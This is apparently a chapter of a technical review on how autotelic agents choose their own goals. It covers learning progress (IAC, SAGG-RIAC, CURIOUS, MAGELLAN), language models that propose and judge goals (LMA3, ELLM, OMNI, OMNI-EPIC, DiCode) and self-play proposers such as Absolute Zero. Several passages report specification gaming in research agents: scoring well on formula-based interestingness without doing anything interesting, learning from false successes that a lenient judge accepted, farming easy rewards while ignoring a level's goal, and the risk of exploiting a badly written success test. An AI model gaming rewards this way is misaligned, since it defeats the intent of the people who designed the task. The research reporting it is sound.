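An agent that invents goals by recombining words soon has more of them than it can practise. At any moment, most aren't worth practising because the agent has either mastered them or can't yet make progress on them. Many autotelic agents, including CURIOUS, therefore choose goals by learning progress. Researchers turned to this signal because the more obvious ones, novelty and surprise, can keep an agent focused on something it will never learn.

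### The noise problem

Rewarding an agent for prediction errors works well in an orderly world. As the agent learns, its errors shrink and so does the reward, so it moves on. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out a flaw in one of his earlier designs, which used this kind of reward. If part of the world is random, the agent's predictions there never improve, so the reward never stops.

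*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes an agent watching a screen of white noise. Each image is new and unpredictable, so a reward for novelty or surprise could keep the agent there forever. Rewarding predictability would be no better, since the agent could stay somewhere dark.

Deterministic events can also surprise a robot. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot that runs into a wall at speed and bounces off in an unexpected direction. The laws of physics determine the bounce, but to predict it the robot would need to know every physical property of its body and the wall. A robot that seeks out large prediction errors might therefore keep crashing into the wall.

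An agent rewarded for *improvement* avoids both the screen and the dark room, because its predictions don't get better in either. The same reasoning applies to goals. The agent's success rate stays at zero on an impossible goal and near 100% on a mastered one, so neither shows progress. Favouring goals of middling difficulty would also exclude both, but not the goal of guessing coin tosses, where the success rate stays at 50% however long the agent practises.

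### From success rates to a choice

Let $C_t(g)$ be the agent's competence on goal $g$ at time $t$, meaning its probability of reaching that goal. Learning progress is the change in competence over a stretch of practice of length $N$:

$$\text{LP}_t(g) = C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g)$$

Most systems use the size of the change and ignore its sign:

$$\text{ALP}_t(g) = \lvert C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g) \rvert$$

This is absolute learning progress. It draws the agent back to goals at which it is getting worse, as well as towards those at which it is getting better. The agent then chooses among $K$ goals with probabilities

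$$p_t(g) = \frac{\rho}{K} + (1 - \rho)\,\frac{\text{ALP}_t(g)}{\sum_{g'} \text{ALP}_t(g')}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of choices that it makes purely at random. If no goal shows any progress, the fraction is undefined and the agent can simply choose at random.

In an invented example with $\rho = 0.2$, a robot arm has four goals. It has almost mastered reaching, is learning to push, can't yet stack and is forgetting how to lift.

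| Goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Absolute progress | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Push | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Stack | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Lift | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The absolute changes add up to 0.51, so the probability of choosing pushing is $0.2/4 + 0.8 \times 0.30/0.51$, or about 0.52. Pushing and lifting have the same current success rate, so a rule based only on difficulty would choose them equally often. Stacking gets only its share of the random choices.

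The formula measures past improvement, but the agent needs to choose goals on which it will improve in the future. The success rate for pushing might stop rising at 0.50, and the arm would keep practising it until the earlier, lower rate dropped out of the comparison. Stacking might become learnable as soon as the arm can lift reliably again, but the arm would discover this only through its random choices. Gaven and colleagues define learning progress as future improvement but use past improvement as a proxy, as nearly all earlier methods did.

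The agent also has to estimate its competence from a limited number of attempts. Suppose its true success rate on a goal stays at 0.5 and it compares two batches of ten attempts. The measured success rates will differ by about 0.18 on average through luck alone, which is nearly as much as the drop for lifting in the table. Taking the absolute value prevents lucky and unlucky batches from cancelling out, so the agent could still choose to practice guessing coin tosses. Larger batches reduce this problem but make the agent slower to notice real changes.

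### Progress in prediction

The first systems measured progress in predicting the world, and did not yet involve goals. In Schmidhuber's 1991 design, one neural network predicts how the environment will respond to an action, and a second learns how large the first network's error is likely to be. After each action both networks learn from the result, and the agent's reward is the fall in expected error:

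$$r = \text{expected error before learning} - \text{expected error after learning}$$

A standard reinforcement learning method then trains the agent to seek out situations where it expects its errors to fall. Schmidhuber tested the design in a simulated world with 100 states, where some responses were random and others followed fixed rules. The agent's errors on the responses that followed rules fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because it soon concentrated on the states where it could improve.

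Oudeyer and colleagues argued that comparing a robot's prediction errors just before and just after a single experience is too sensitive to chance. Averaging errors over a longer period helps, but then the robot may compare errors from different activities. If it stops trying to grip an object and does something easier to predict, its average error falls even though it has learned nothing. A robot rewarded whenever its average error falls would learn to keep switching activities.

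Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity divides the robot's possible situations and actions into regions, each with its own predictor and record of errors, so that it can measure progress separately in each. The program begins with one region. Once a region contains about 250 examples, the program splits it in two so that the examples within each part vary as little as possible. To choose an action, the program lists some candidates and usually picks the one whose region has had the largest recent fall in prediction error.

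They tried this on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy that responded to the robot's sounds. One range of pitches made the toy move at random. Another made it jump to the robot, so the distance between them was easy to predict. A third made the toy stop, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. After about 250 random actions, the robot concentrated on making the toy jump. Once it could predict the result well, it switched to stopping the toy and varying its own movements. It largely avoided the sounds that made the toy move randomly.

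Over 100 runs, the robot learned to predict its distance from the stopped toy about 2.6 times faster than with random actions. It also learned faster than a version that sought out the largest expected errors. But random exploration was ahead for roughly the first 3,000 actions, because a third of its sounds happened to stop the toy while the curious robot was still focused on the easy case. Starting with easy things therefore delays learning if a person only cares about one of the harder ones.

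The same program controlled the robot dog on a play mat. To see how much the robot's development varied, Oudeyer and colleagues built a simulation from several thousand recorded actions and ran it 200 times. The simulated robot always reached a period of repeatedly biting the toy it could bite, and in 78% of runs it reached a similar period of hitting the toy it could swing. Only 34% of runs followed the full sequence the researchers looked for, in which the robot first looks around, then bites and hits without aiming, and then learns to aim. The program and the robot's surroundings tended to produce these stages, but the order could vary.

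### Progress on goals

A robot that wants to predict everything may learn ten ways to push a ball forward, when it would be more useful to push the ball in ten directions. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, use this example to explain why they moved learning progress from predictions to goals. Their system, SAGG-RIAC, picks a point for the end of a robot arm to reach, tries to get there and scores the attempt:

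$$C = -\,\frac{\text{distance from the goal at the end}}{\text{distance from the goal at the start}}$$

Competence here is a graded score, not a probability of success. The score is 0 if the arm reached the point and −1 if the arm ended up farther from it than it started.

The system splits the space of goals into regions, much as Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity splits situations. It measures how interesting each region is by the absolute difference between the older and newer scores there. In about 70% of cases, it selects a region with probability proportional to its interest and draws a random goal from it. In 20%, it draws a goal from anywhere in the space. In the remaining 10%, it selects an interesting region and sets a goal close to the one on which it did worst.

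The researchers tested SAGG-RIAC on a simulated arm with 15 joints that could reach less than a ninth of the area from which the system drew goals. The system learned, without being told where the arm's reach ended, to set most of its goals within reach, but only after a phase of aiming almost entirely at points the arm couldn't reach. The early regions were large and contained small parts of the reachable area, so their average scores started high and fell as more attempts failed. Because the system rated interest by the absolute value of the change in score, it treated this fall as interesting. The problem disappeared as the system split the regions more finely.

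When most of the available goals were reachable, choosing goals by learning progress produced faster and better learning than choosing them at random. The method still worked when the goal space was 100 times as large as its reachable part, but at 400 times, moving the joints at random worked better. Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a person still had to set at least rough limits on the goal space.

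The humanoid robot in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* had several goal spaces involving different objects, some of which could serve as tools for moving others. As with hindsight relabelling, a failed attempt at one goal could help the robot with others, so attempts at impossible goals were less wasteful. The robot progressed from simple skills to nested tool use. Exploring varied goals could teach it complex skills more efficiently than practising only those skills, because the easier goals served as stepping stones. Its learning method was simple enough to run on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, cheap computer.

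CURIOUS, which controls the arm with two cubes, applies the probability formula to kinds of goal, such as pushing and lifting. A single neural network handles all of them, so training on one kind can worsen performance on another. In one run, the arm's success at lifting dropped around episode 80,000. The drop increased the absolute value of progress on lifting, so the program had the arm practice lifting more.

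Colas and colleagues then tested the effect by shifting the sensor reading for the second cube partway through training, which made the arm much worse at pushing that cube. The arm regained 95% of its earlier overall performance in 43,000 episodes when it chose goals by progress, compared with 78,000 when it chose at random. In another test, they added up to seven kinds of impossible goal, involving cubes that moved randomly out of reach. An arm choosing at random among four achievable kinds and seven impossible ones wastes nearly two thirds of its attempts. The advantage of choosing by progress grew with the number of impossible kinds.

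This is good evidence that learning progress can deal with unlearnable goals, although the arm never had to choose among more than eleven kinds. Colas and colleagues also note that their running averages react slowly, so the arm kept practising kinds of goal it had already mastered and was late to detect when others became learnable. The choice of measure matters too, as an earlier system they cite calculated progress from errors in its estimates of future reward and did no better than random goal selection.

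### MAGELLAN

An agent can regularly test itself on four kinds of goal, but testing itself on 25,000 goals expressed as sentences would take far too long. Instead, it could update its estimate for each goal only when it practises that goal, which requires no extra testing. But this misses transfer between goals. An agent that learns to grow carrots probably gets better at growing tomatoes too, but its estimate for tomatoes won't change until it practises growing them. Grouping similar goals solves part of the problem, but usually requires an expert to define the groups. It also assumes that the agent is equally good at everything in a group and that practice in one group doesn't help with another.

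MAGELLAN, a system by Gaven and colleagues, uses the agent's own language model to predict how likely the agent is to succeed at a goal. The model is Flan-T5 with 248 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Its input is a text that states the goal, such as "Grow lion", and lists the objects in the scene. The model turns this text into a list of numbers, which a small additional network converts into $C_\theta(g)$, the estimated probability of success at goal $g$, where $\theta$ are the estimator's weights.

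The estimator learns from the results of up to 5,000 recent attempts. With $r = 1$ for a success and $r = 0$ for a failure, training minimizes

$$-\left[\, r \log C_\theta(g) + (1 - r) \log\left(1 - C_\theta(g)\right) \right]$$

This penalty is largest when the estimator makes a confident but wrong prediction. Training changes how the model represents goals, so a result on one goal also shifts the estimates for similar goals, without anyone having to define groups of goals.

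To calculate progress, the agent also needs to know how competent it was earlier. MAGELLAN stores the last 100 versions of the estimator's trained weights, and runs the same goal through the newest and oldest of them:

$$\text{ALP}_t(g) = \lvert C_{\theta_t}(g) - C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g) \rvert$$

The old weights work on any sentence, so the agent can estimate its progress even on a goal it has never tried. It then chooses goals in proportion to these estimates. The share of random choices starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

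The policy and the estimator use the same underlying model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. Gaven and colleagues also tried an estimator without an adapter, so that only the small network on top could learn. Agents with this estimator never got beyond growing plants, while agents with separate adapters learned every category. Sharing one adapter between the policy and the estimator gave results in between.

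The pretrained model's knowledge of words was not enough by itself. At the start of training, its representations did not visibly separate possible goals from impossible ones. By the end, the estimator had grouped the goals by category, and many of the impossible ones by which object was missing. A larger model might start with more useful representations, but the experiments used only this model.

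### The Little-Zoo tests

In Little-Zoo, a text world based on Playground, each goal combines an instruction with a particular set of objects. Water makes a plant grow, a grown plant feeds a herbivore, and a grown herbivore feeds a carnivore. Goals range from picking something up, which takes two actions, to growing a lion, which takes at least ten. The reason a goal is impossible can be easy to miss. For example, a lion can't be grown if the scene contains a baby lion and a baby cow but no water.

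There are nearly 20 million combinations. For the main training experiment, the researchers drew 25,000, of which 80% were impossible and only about one in a thousand involved growing a carnivore. They compared MAGELLAN with four other ways of estimating progress:

- stopping regularly to test the agent on every goal;
- stopping to test it on a sample from each expert-defined group;
- keeping a separate record of practice results for each goal;
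- keeping one record for each expert-defined group.

The expert groups were a considerable advantage because they matched the environment's hidden categories exactly, with all the impossible goals in a group of their own.

The first experiment measured how accurately each method estimated competence, with up to 100,000 goals. MAGELLAN was about as accurate as the methods that used expert groups, and it needed no extra test episodes. Testing by group took 2,048 episodes per group for every 1,000 episodes of training. Testing every goal took too much computation to run, so the researchers assumed its estimates would be perfect and calculated how much testing it would have required.

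The agents then trained for 500,000 episodes, with eight runs per method. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups that reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category. Agents that kept records by expert group learned faster, mainly because of how they made their random choices. They picked one of five groups at random, so a fifth of their random choices were impossible goals. MAGELLAN picked at random from all the goals, and four fifths of those choices were impossible. Even at the end of training, when 20% of its choices were random, impossible goals picked this way took up about 16% of its attempts.

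The next test used goals that the agents had never practised. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, where 0 is a perfect prediction.

| Goal category | MAGELLAN | Separate record for each goal | Record for each expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick something up | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
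| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The separate-record method predicts a success rate of zero for any new goal, because it has no record for that goal. It scored perfectly on carnivores only because its agents never learned to grow them. MAGELLAN did almost as well as the method that was told each new goal's group, but both overestimated their agents' success on new carnivore goals.

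Finally, the researchers replaced all the goals at ten different points in training. When the agent was in the middle of learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN estimated high learning progress for the new carnivore goals, so the agent continued with them and did as well as the agent with expert groups. When the agent had stopped making progress on anything, MAGELLAN's estimates didn't help, and the agent with expert groups found something new to learn sooner.

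These results show that a language model can learn to track its own progress over a large set of sentences. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalizing the results to open-ended learning in the real world, because the model was small and the environment tightly controlled. The agent also chose its goals from a list the researchers had generated, so the tests don't show how well MAGELLAN would work with goals an agent invents.

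### Progress on what?

Researchers are still revising how they measure learning progress. An agent that adapts quickly may do badly on its first try at a task but well after a little practice. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests comparing how well an agent performs after adapting to a task with how well it did after adapting at an earlier stage of training, but leaves testing this idea to future work.

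A harder problem is that learning progress doesn't measure whether a goal is worth reaching. If an agent got steadily better at putting containers inside other containers, as in many of the ScienceWorld agent's goals, the formula would count this the same as progress on any other goal. Little-Zoo avoids the question by scoring the agent on its average success across all goals, weighted equally.

A goal can be worth practising because it helps with other goals. In Little-Zoo, an agent has to be able to grow plants before it can grow lions, but the formula does not score growing plants any higher for this. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) uses absolute learning progress as a baseline, and its own method also factors in a task's feasibility and "downstream potential". This could help an agent choose better intermediate goals, but someone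 or something still has to decide which later goals matter.

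## Language models that propose and judge goals for a learning agent

People write a great deal about what they do and why, so a language model trained on that writing might have learned something about which goals are worth reaching. Since 2023, several research groups have built agents on this assumption. A pretrained language model proposes goals, judges whether the agent reached them, or does both, while a separate policy learns to act. The first of these systems used models such as GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Their error rates are out of date, but newer systems have kept much of the design.

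### One episode in LMA3

LMA3, the agent in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, uses ChatGPT for three jobs, each with its own prompt. A relabeller describes what the agent achieved, a reward function judges success, and a generator composes new goals. IMAGINE used a simulated caregiver, a trained network and a word-swapping rule for these jobs.

The agent acts in CookingWorld, a text-based kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. Each episode lasts 25 actions, and the agent starts with no goals. To show ChatGPT what they wanted, the researchers put a sample episode into the prompts. In steps 52 to 56 of the sample, the player slices an orange bell pepper, roasts a white onion in the oven, fries a carrot, roasts the pepper and walks into a corridor.

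The relabeller reads this record and lists up to ten things the player achieved and the step at which each was complete. The sample answers include "slice and cook an orange ingredient" (step 55) and "find out whether the keyholder has something on it" (step 56). This is hindsight relabelling in words, since the achievements count whether or not the player was trying for them. For each description, the program saves the actions up to that step as a way of reaching that goal.

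The reward function takes the same record and a list containing the goal the agent was pursuing, its subgoals and the relabeller's descriptions, which need checking because the relabeller may have described something that didn't happen. In the sample, "cook an orange ingredient" passes at step 54 because carrots are orange, while "move north, then move south" fails because the player only went north.

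The generator then receives the record of the last episode and a list of up to 60 goals the agent has reached before. It proposes a new goal and breaks it into two to four goals from the list. After the sample episode, it could combine roasting an onion and frying a carrot into a vegetable dish. In one run, it proposed a meal of roasted sliced potato and fried diced apple, with three subgoals: dice and fry the apple, slice the potato, and cook the potato in the oven.

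The part of LMA3 that learns is a simple dictionary that pairs each goal with the shortest sequence of actions known to reach it. To pursue a new goal, the agent plays back the sequences for its subgoals in order, sometimes cutting the last one short, and then takes random actions, favouring ones it has rarely tried. Playback works because the kitchen is identical in every episode. LMA3 therefore tests whether a language model can supply goals, but provides little evidence about whether an agent can learn flexible skills from them.

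### What LMA3 found in the kitchen

In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 differently worded goals. Many of these must be near-duplicates, so the researchers also measured variety by the verb that begins each goal. If $p_s$ is the share of goals that begin with verb $s$, the measure is

$$D^q = \left(\sum_s p_s^{\,q}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}$$

With $q = 0$, this is the number of different verbs. As $q$ approaches 1, rare verbs count for less. The measure is crude because it counts "grab" and "pick up" as two kinds of goal.

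The researchers removed parts of the system to find out where the variety came from. The goal generator, which LMA3 switches on after 4,000 episodes, added only a little. Variety rose more, and stayed higher, when the researchers replaced eleven plain sample goals in the relabeller's prompt, such as roasting a white onion, with eleven more elaborate ones, such as using the oven for the second time. Variety fell sharply when the prompts no longer asked the model to reason step by step. The generator also repeated goals, and nearly all of its proposals were recipes. The researchers attribute this to the kitchen setting, which offers little else to do.

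They also wrote a list of 69 ordinary kitchen goals, such as slicing the red apple, and didn't show it to the agent. Using a perfect relabeller, they found working sequences for 98% of the list in the agent's memory. A version without the generator or the elaborate examples also reached 98%. For everyday goals, it was enough to act partly at random and have a language model describe the results.

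The judge was the weak point. On 100 episodes that people had also labelled, it rejected 9% of the real successes and accepted 9% of the real failures. Accepting failures matters more when a goal is hard, because more attempts fail. If 100 of an agent's 1,000 attempts succeeded, the judge would accept 91 of the successes and 81 of the 900 failures, so nearly half of the "successes" the agent learned from would be false. LMA3's memory could make this worse because it keeps only the shortest sequence for each goal, so a false success that took fewer steps could replace a sequence that worked.

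People make such mistakes too. In one of their own sample answers, the researchers wrote that the player cut a potato at step 84, but the player had only picked it up by then and cut it at step 85. A sequence that ended at step 84 would leave the potato uncut.

### Rewarding an agent for taking suggestions

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, used suggestions more directly. Their method, ELLM, gives the language model a description of what the agent can see and asks what to do next. A second program describes in words what the agent actually does. If this caption $c$ is similar enough to any suggested goal $g_i$, the agent receives a reward:

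$$r = \begin{cases} \Delta & \text{if } \Delta > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \Delta = \max_i \, \cos\left(E(c), E(g_i)\right)$$

Here $E$ is a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, the cosine measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction, and $T$ is a threshold. The agent can earn each goal's reward only once per episode, which stops it from repeating an easy goal.

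The main test was Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which players gather materials and make tools. The agents could choose from 260 actions, many of them nonsensical, such as drinking a tree. ELLM's agents unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode without receiving the game's reward. Agents that sought only novelty unlocked fewer than three, and agents rewarded for exactly the right goals unlocked about nine.

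The researchers sorted the goals the model suggested and the goals for which agents received a reward.

| Kind of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the current situation | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in the game | 5.0% | 0% |

Infeasible goals did little direct harm, because an agent can't collect a reward for something it can't do. Senseless goals could earn a reward more easily, because the program counted a goal as reached if the agent tried the action in front of the right object, even if the attempt had no effect.

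Goals that the model never suggested were a more serious problem. It never proposed making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone, and the agent had no way to correct the omission. The prompt also helped considerably, since six of the ten different sensible goals for which agents received rewards had appeared in it as examples. With only two sample goals in the prompt, the share of suggestions that were sensible fell to 34.1%, yet agents explored about as well, so the accuracy of suggestions is an imperfect guide to their usefulness.

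Comparing sentences also produced false successes. When the researchers replaced the exact captions with ones from a network trained partly on human descriptions, agents often received rewards for achievements they hadn't unlocked, especially if the two descriptions shared a word such as "wood". The judge also missed every case of chopping grass, because people had described the resulting sapling instead of the chopping. ELLM still worked reasonably well with these captions.

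Du and colleagues also trained agents that could not see the suggested goals, and these explored about as well as agents that could. Because such an agent receives no goal as input, only the whole system, including the language model, could count as autotelic.

A newer language model did not make ELLM much stronger. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, reran ELLM with DeepSeek-V3 on a faster version of Crafter. ELLM scored 28.4%, compared with 24.8% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm without a language model, but that gap is smaller than the variation between PPO's runs. ELLM was also about 150 times slower, even though the researchers asked for goals only once every 200 steps to save time.

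Their own method has a language model write a program that generates goals, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a new answer each time. The model updates the goals' priorities every two million steps and rules out actions that don't fit the current goals. The method scored 33.8%, well below the 50.5% of human experts. In longer runs it reached 43.9%, but only 38.5% when the agent always had to follow the model's restrictions, because following them strictly helped at first but limited the agent later.

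### A model of what people find interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) combines estimates of learning progress, which neither LMA3 nor ELLM makes, with a language model's judgments of which tasks are interesting. These judgments are meant to keep an agent from, for example, endlessly rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. Earlier researchers had tried to define "interesting" with formulas, but agents found ways to score well without doing anything interesting. OMNI instead gives GPT-3 or GPT-4 a list of tasks the agent already does well and prompts it to pick others that a person would find interesting to learn next.

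If $w(g)$ is the weight that a task gets from learning progress, OMNI chooses tasks with probabilities

$$p(g) \propto w(g) \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model calls the task interesting} \\ 0.001 & \text{if it calls the task boring} \end{cases}$$

The agent therefore almost never practises a boring task, however much progress it is making on it.

In Crafter, the researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent always failed. The boring tasks were repeats, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood. A second test used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks made by chaining simple instructions. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

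| Test | Random choice | Learning progress | Learning progress and interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulated kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI's agents learned more tasks in total even though they mostly ignored the boring ones. Harder tasks in Crafter require the player to gather materials repeatedly, so an agent that practises making tools probably learns to collect several pieces of wood along the way.

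The Crafter result shows that filtering out near-duplicates helps and that a language model can do the filtering. The model did almost as well as a perfect filter that applied the researchers' own labels, though the researchers had decided beforehand that repeats were boring. OMNI again did better than learning progress alone when they tested combinations of tasks and tasks with two names. But recognising that "gather wood" and "collect wood" are the same task requires much less judgment than deciding whether wood is worth collecting.

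The kitchen test comes closer to open-ended goal setting, because GPT-4 proposed the tasks and wrote the conditions for success in code. But the other two methods received randomly assembled tasks with up to ten stages, and most of these tasks were too hard. The 13 to 2 result shows that GPT-4 proposed more learnable tasks than a random generator did, but not how much of the advantage came from the tasks being interesting and how much from their being easy.

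### Writing the world as well as the goal

An agent that stays in one environment, such as a kitchen, eventually runs out of new things to do, whatever proposes its goals. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) have the language model create new environments as well as goals. The model first describes a task in words, drawing on similar tasks that the agent has learned or failed to learn. It then writes Python code for a physics simulator that specifies the objects, the rewards and a separate test of success. Given another prompt, a language model compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new. If the agent can't learn the task, the model revises the code, for example by removing obstacles. A task that the agent still can't learn after revision is recorded as a failure.

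In one run, a simulated R2D2 robot that could only move, turn and jump learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. The model then proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross it. After the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. The run produced 16 learned tasks, six failures and one task that the model rejected as uninteresting. No single agent acquired all 16 skills, because each task had its own policy, which started from the policy for the most similar learned task.

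A much longer run of 200 rounds produced a wide variety of tasks, but without any training. To save computing time, the researchers assumed that the robot would succeed at every task, so the variety is evidence only about the generator.

Testing success with code is more exact than asking a chatbot for its opinion, but the language model still has to write the right test. When 50 people assessed the robot's attempts, their verdicts agreed with the code's results 72.7% of the time. Faldor and colleagues kept the test separate from the reward so that the robot wouldn't learn to exploit the test, but a robot can still pass a badly written test by accident.

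The researchers' main measure of progress counts tasks that are learnable, solved and interesting compared with earlier ones. By this measure, the system kept progressing for as long as they could afford to run it. But a language model decided which tasks were interesting, so the measure can't show whether a person would have found them interesting too.

### Back to goals that people chose

More recent work has often used language models to help agents reach a target that designers have set. *ARM-FM* (2025) has a model divide a task into stages and attach a reward to each. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent trained with PPO made almost no progress towards mining a diamond when rewarded only for the diamond. With the model's staged rewards, it consistently learned the sequence from wood to stone to iron to diamond.

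*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) applies the approach of OMNI-EPIC to a single game, Craftax, a larger relative of Crafter with dungeons and combat. Its system, DiCode, gives a language model the agent's success rate on each achievement, and the model writes practice levels that can change the map, the agent's equipment or the rules of combat. DiCode starts from levels the agent can already handle and favours those with a high $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, which means levels the agent solves about half the time. Agents trained this way had a mean return (total reward per game) 17% higher than agents trained with the best earlier method. They also won some late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods had always lost.

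At first, though, agents had little reason to pursue the goals of these levels. Craftax offers easy rewards for things like eating and collecting wood, and an agent could do well by gathering those and ignoring the level's goal. This also misled the language model, which couldn't distinguish a level that was too hard from one the agent wasn't attempting. Mitsides and colleagues fixed this by paying a bonus for reaching the goal,

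$$B_t = \max(d,\; 2R_{t-1}),$$

where $R_{t-1}$ is the agent's recent average return in the real game and $d$ is a minimum. Reaching the goal then always pays more than an ordinary game does. A proposed goal has no effect on a learning agent unless something in the agent's training makes it matter.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, asked how much of DiCode's success depended on the language model. They kept DiCode's learning agent but replaced the language model with rules written by people who knew the game's recipes, dungeon floors and achievements. The rules choose an achievement to practise, start the agent from progress it has already made and adjust the difficulty.

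| Source of practice tasks in Craftax | Mean return |
|---|---|
| None, only the ordinary game | 41.91 |
| Hand-written rules | 46.70 |
| DiCode, language model with 80 billion parameters | 45.88 |
| DiCode, language model with 235 billion parameters | 48.55 |

The DiCode figures come from the DiCode paper itself, so small differences may not mean much. Still, hand-written rules did about as well as the smaller model, and only the larger model did better. In this game, the language model seems to contribute mainly facts about how things work, most of which people who know the game can supply themselves. A model would save more work in a world whose rules nobody has written down, provided its training text covered that world.

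The same researchers found that sensible-looking guidance can backfire. They added a rule to a version of DiCode that let agents practise an achievement only after they had reached a 30% success rate on everything it required. No agent reached 30% at entering the gnomish mines, so 27 of the game's 67 achievements stayed locked. When the researchers randomly scrambled the list of requirements, all three agents trained with it did better on the tracked skills than agents with the correct list. The problem wasn't visible in the game's overall score, which averaged about 44 with or without the restrictions, but agents without them beat gnome warriors in 15% of games, compared with under 2% for agents with them.

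### Does human text teach a model what is worth doing?

The experiments support a modest version of the assumption. A language model often proposes goals that are possible, differ from earlier ones and lead towards something people value. This is an advantage for an agent that would otherwise attempt impossible actions, such as drinking a tree.

But nearly all the tests measure success against lists that people wrote: the achievements in a game, 69 things to do in a kitchen, or 15 tasks labelled interesting. Crafter and Craftax also resemble Minecraft, which people have written about extensively, and one of ELLM's prompts includes an instruction to use knowledge of Minecraft. A model can do well on these tests by recalling what players usually do next, without any general ability to tell worthwhile goals from pointless ones.

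People don't always agree about what is worthwhile, either. In ELLM's second test, the agent had to tidy a simulated house by moving misplaced items to where ordinary people had said in a survey that the objects belonged. The language model recognised wrong places 88% to 94% of the time, but right places only 50% to 88%, depending on the room. Some of the answers counted as errors were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table. Comparing a model's goals with those people choose for themselves would test the assumption more directly.

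It is also unclear whether these models propose anything new. Faldor and colleagues searched online for the environments their system wrote and didn't find them, but they could not rule out similar ones in the training data. They argue that even familiar environments would be useful for training. That may be true for a robot learning to cross bridges, but an agent meant to discover new kinds of activity would need more than familiar environments.

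Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to fail once a system optimises hard against it, because the system will find tasks that the model rates as interesting but that bore people. They propose continually retraining the model on human ratings. This could correct bad judgments, but would also tie the agent more closely to what the raters already find interesting.

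## Language models trained on tasks they set themselves

The language models in LMA3, ELLM and OMNI supply goals but don't learn. MAGELLAN trains its language model, but that model doesn't invent its goals. Since 2025, several groups have combined goal-setting and learning by training one language model as both a proposer, which writes tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. The results from both roles update the model's weights. Researchers call this self-play. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) traces it to robotics, where one agent set tasks for another and earned a reward when the other failed.

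### The puzzles in Absolute Zero

The best-known example comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*. Every task starts from a program, an input and the output that the program produces. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest:

- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
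- **Induction:** given some pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

Suppose a program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results. With the input [1, 2, 3], the output is 12. In the abduction version, the solver could also answer [6], because any input that gives 12 counts as correct.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on the input to get the output, so the proposer doesn't have to supply the answer. The system rejects programs that crash, use forbidden modules or give different outputs when run twice. For induction, the proposer takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description. The solver is given half of the resulting input-output pairs and has to write a program that works on the other half.

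Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Later prompts for deduction and abduction gave the proposer six earlier tasks and an instruction to produce something different.

To score a proposed task, the system has the solver attempt it eight times. If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

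If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. One success gives 0.875, the highest possible reward, and seven give 0.125. The proposer also loses points for invalid tasks, and the solver loses points for wrong or badly formatted answers.

### Difficulty is not learning progress

Zhao and colleagues describe a model that proposes tasks to maximize its own learning progress, but its reward measures only how hard a task is now. The reward is the fraction of the solver's attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail. If a program scrambles its input too thoroughly for the solver to follow and then returns 0, 1, 2 or 3, the solver can only guess, and succeeds a quarter of the time. The proposer's reward is 0.75 when two of the eight guesses are right, and it averages about 0.65 because all eight fail roughly one time in ten.

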